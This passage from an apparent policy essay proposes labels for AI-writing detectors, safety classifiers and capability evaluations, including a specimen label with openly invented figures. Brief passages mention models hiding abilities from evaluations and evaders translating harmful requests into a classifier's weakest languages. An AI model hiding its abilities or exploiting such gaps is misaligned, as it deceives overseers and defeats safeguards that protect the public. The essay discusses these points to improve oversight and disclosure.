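Existing law may make a new labelling duty unnecessary. The FTC dealt with Workado's accuracy claims without having to define an AI detector, whereas the health-record rule's broad definition covered trivial tools as well as serious ones. Contracts, unlike labels, can also bind the customer. A detector's maker could forbid universities to punish students on a score alone and suspend the accounts of those that did. A large university system could refuse to buy a detector unless it got error rates for the kinds of essay its students write and a right to test the product. These terms could change in months, while the EU's labelling duties will have taken more than three years to apply.

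This case is strongest when the buyer is powerful and cares about errors. It is weaker for the people being assessed, since they don't negotiate the contract. A maker gains little by suspending a paying customer, and a small college usually has to accept standard terms. English law lets a contract give outsiders the right to enforce a term, so a university could insist on that right for its students, but it would be inviting claims against itself. Advertising law doesn't require sellers to publish their error rates either, as the Workado order shows.

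### A specimen label

The label below is for a fictional detector, and all its figures are invented. The lines an instructor needs come first because Gerke cites evidence that people are more likely to read what is at the top.

| Marlowe Text Check 3.1 | Fictional product, invented figures |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimates whether AI wrote most of an undergraduate essay, to help an instructor decide whether to ask how the student wrote it. |
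| Uses to avoid | Do not use the score to set a grade, decide a misconduct case, screen applications or prove that a student did not use AI. |
| Confirmation step | Check drafts or version history, and ask the student to explain the essay. Have someone who has not seen the score judge this evidence. If you have only the score, take no action. |
| User | University instructors who have completed the training. |
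| Tested inputs | English prose of 400 to 5,000 words: 20,000 human essays from 2015–2021 (2,000 by second-language writers) and 4,000 essays by six AI models released before July 2026. |
| Threshold | Flags scores of 0.90 or more. The maker chose this before testing, and users cannot change it. |
| Error rates | Flags 0.5% of human essays (95% interval 0.4–0.6%), and 1.2% of those by second-language writers (0.8–1.8%). Misses 15% of AI essays (14–16%). |
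| Share of flags that are right | 63% if AI wrote 1% of the essays, 95% if it wrote 10%, and 99% if it wrote 30%. For second-language writers: 42%, 89% and 97%. |
| Limitations | Unreliable on lists, tables and code. Flags 3–40% of human essays that AI has edited, depending on the amount of editing. Cannot tell whether the instructor allowed AI. |
| Version and expiry | Version 3.1, tested September 2026. Figures expire on March 31, 2027, or at the next update if that is sooner. |

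The separate figures for second-language writers matter most where AI use is rare. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, most flags overall would be right, but most flags on second-language writers would be wrong. This assumes the detector catches the same share of AI essays in both groups, which the maker would need to check.

The six-month expiry period for the figures is arbitrary, and frequent retesting would cost a small maker proportionally more than a large one. After the expiry date, the software could mark each result as out of date. An instructor would be more likely to notice that than a line on the label.

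The next table matches each line with the types of misuse it addresses and with those who could enforce it.

| Line | Misuse it addresses | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Wrong decision | A regulator, if the maker advertises other uses; an appeal panel, if an instructor adopts one |
| Uses to avoid | Wrong decision | An appeal panel, ombudsman or court |
| Confirmation step | Skipped confirmation | An appeal panel, ombudsman or court |
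| User | Wrong user | The maker and the university, by controlling accounts |
| Tested inputs | Wrong input or population | The software, for length and language; an appeal panel, for the rest |
| Threshold | Wrong threshold | The software |
| Error rates | Skipped confirmation, by showing that flags can be wrong | An advertising regulator, if the figures are false |
| Share of flags that are right | Skipped confirmation, wrong decision | An advertising regulator, if the figures are false |
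| Limitations | Wrong input, wrong decision | An appeal panel |
| Version and expiry | Wrong input, such as text from newer models | The software; the buyer, through its contract |

The software can't enforce the label's lines about what an instructor does with the score, so a university that adopted the label would still need a rule requiring its appeal panels to apply it.

### Changes for a classifier or an evaluation

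The intended-use line on a safety classifier's label would state the policy the classifier applies and the action a flag can justify, such as refusing a message. The intended user would be a developer. The description of tested inputs would cover languages, types of harm and requests reworded to evade the classifier. Developers often choose their own threshold, so the label should give error rates at several.

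The base rates would be much lower. When one request in 100,000 was harmful, under 1% of the flags from the illustrative classifier described earlier were correct. That share would be 49% if one request in 1,000 were harmful and 98% if one in 20 were. The confirmation step would require a person to review the conversation before the company bans an account or calls the police, but the software could refuse a message without that review. The figures would expire when the maker updates the classifier or the customer changes the policy.

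The label needs bigger changes to fit an evaluation. The intended use would be the conclusion the evaluation can support, such as "this model could not complete these tasks with this much help". The tested-inputs line would list the exact model, prompts, tools and number of attempts. The threshold would become the score at which the company would change its decision, and the company would write that score down before the test.

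The error rates and predictive values would often have to be listed as "unknown", because testers lack models with a known dangerous ability. They can partly make up for this by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether the evaluation finds it, although a model that hides an ability for other reasons may behave differently. The uses to avoid would include citing the result to advertise a different version of the model. A separate team would confirm the result using different methods, and the result would expire when the model was trained further or given new tools.

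### Tools without a seller

A duty on makers is hard to apply to a free detector that a student wrote for a research paper or somebody posted anonymously. Many safety classifiers have a known maker but are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model and run it privately. The maker can publish a label, but a user can change the threshold, remove a built-in limit or ignore the expiry date.

Websites that host models could require a completed label before listing a model. This would produce more labels, though not necessarily accurate ones, and researchers might stop sharing early work if a mistake on a label could lead to a fine. An exemption for research would help them, but companies could easily abuse it, as sellers of diagnostic tests have done with "research only" labels.

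It seems more practical to put the duty on whoever uses an unlabelled tool to judge other people. A university that relied on a free detector would have to produce the missing figures itself, as a US laboratory must when it modifies a test. An appeal panel could refuse to consider the detector's score until the university had done so. This would work even if nobody could find the detector's author, but it would not help freelancers, because their clients don't answer to an appeal panel.

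### Details that would help evaders

A label that discloses a tool's limits also shows people how to evade it. A student could learn from the specimen that the detector doesn't assess essays under 400 words and doesn't cover the newest AI models. A classifier's label that listed its weakest languages would be more dangerous, because someone seeking instructions for a weapon could translate the request into one of them. Publishing an evaluation's questions could reveal hazardous information or let developers train on the answers.

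Makers can usually publish false positive rates in full, because these are mostly useful to honest people. Figures on what a tool misses are more useful to evaders, so a maker could publish an overall miss rate and give the breakdown by language or evasion method only to buyers, regulators and independent testers. It could also fix a newly discovered weakness before describing it in public, as software companies often do with security flaws.

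However, a maker could hide poor results in the confidential part, so somebody independent has to read it. Secrecy also offers little protection for a tool that anyone can run, because an evader can try different wordings until one gets through. Withholding details is therefore easier to justify for a classifier that a company runs on its own servers, where it can notice and block repeated attempts, than for a free detector on a public website.
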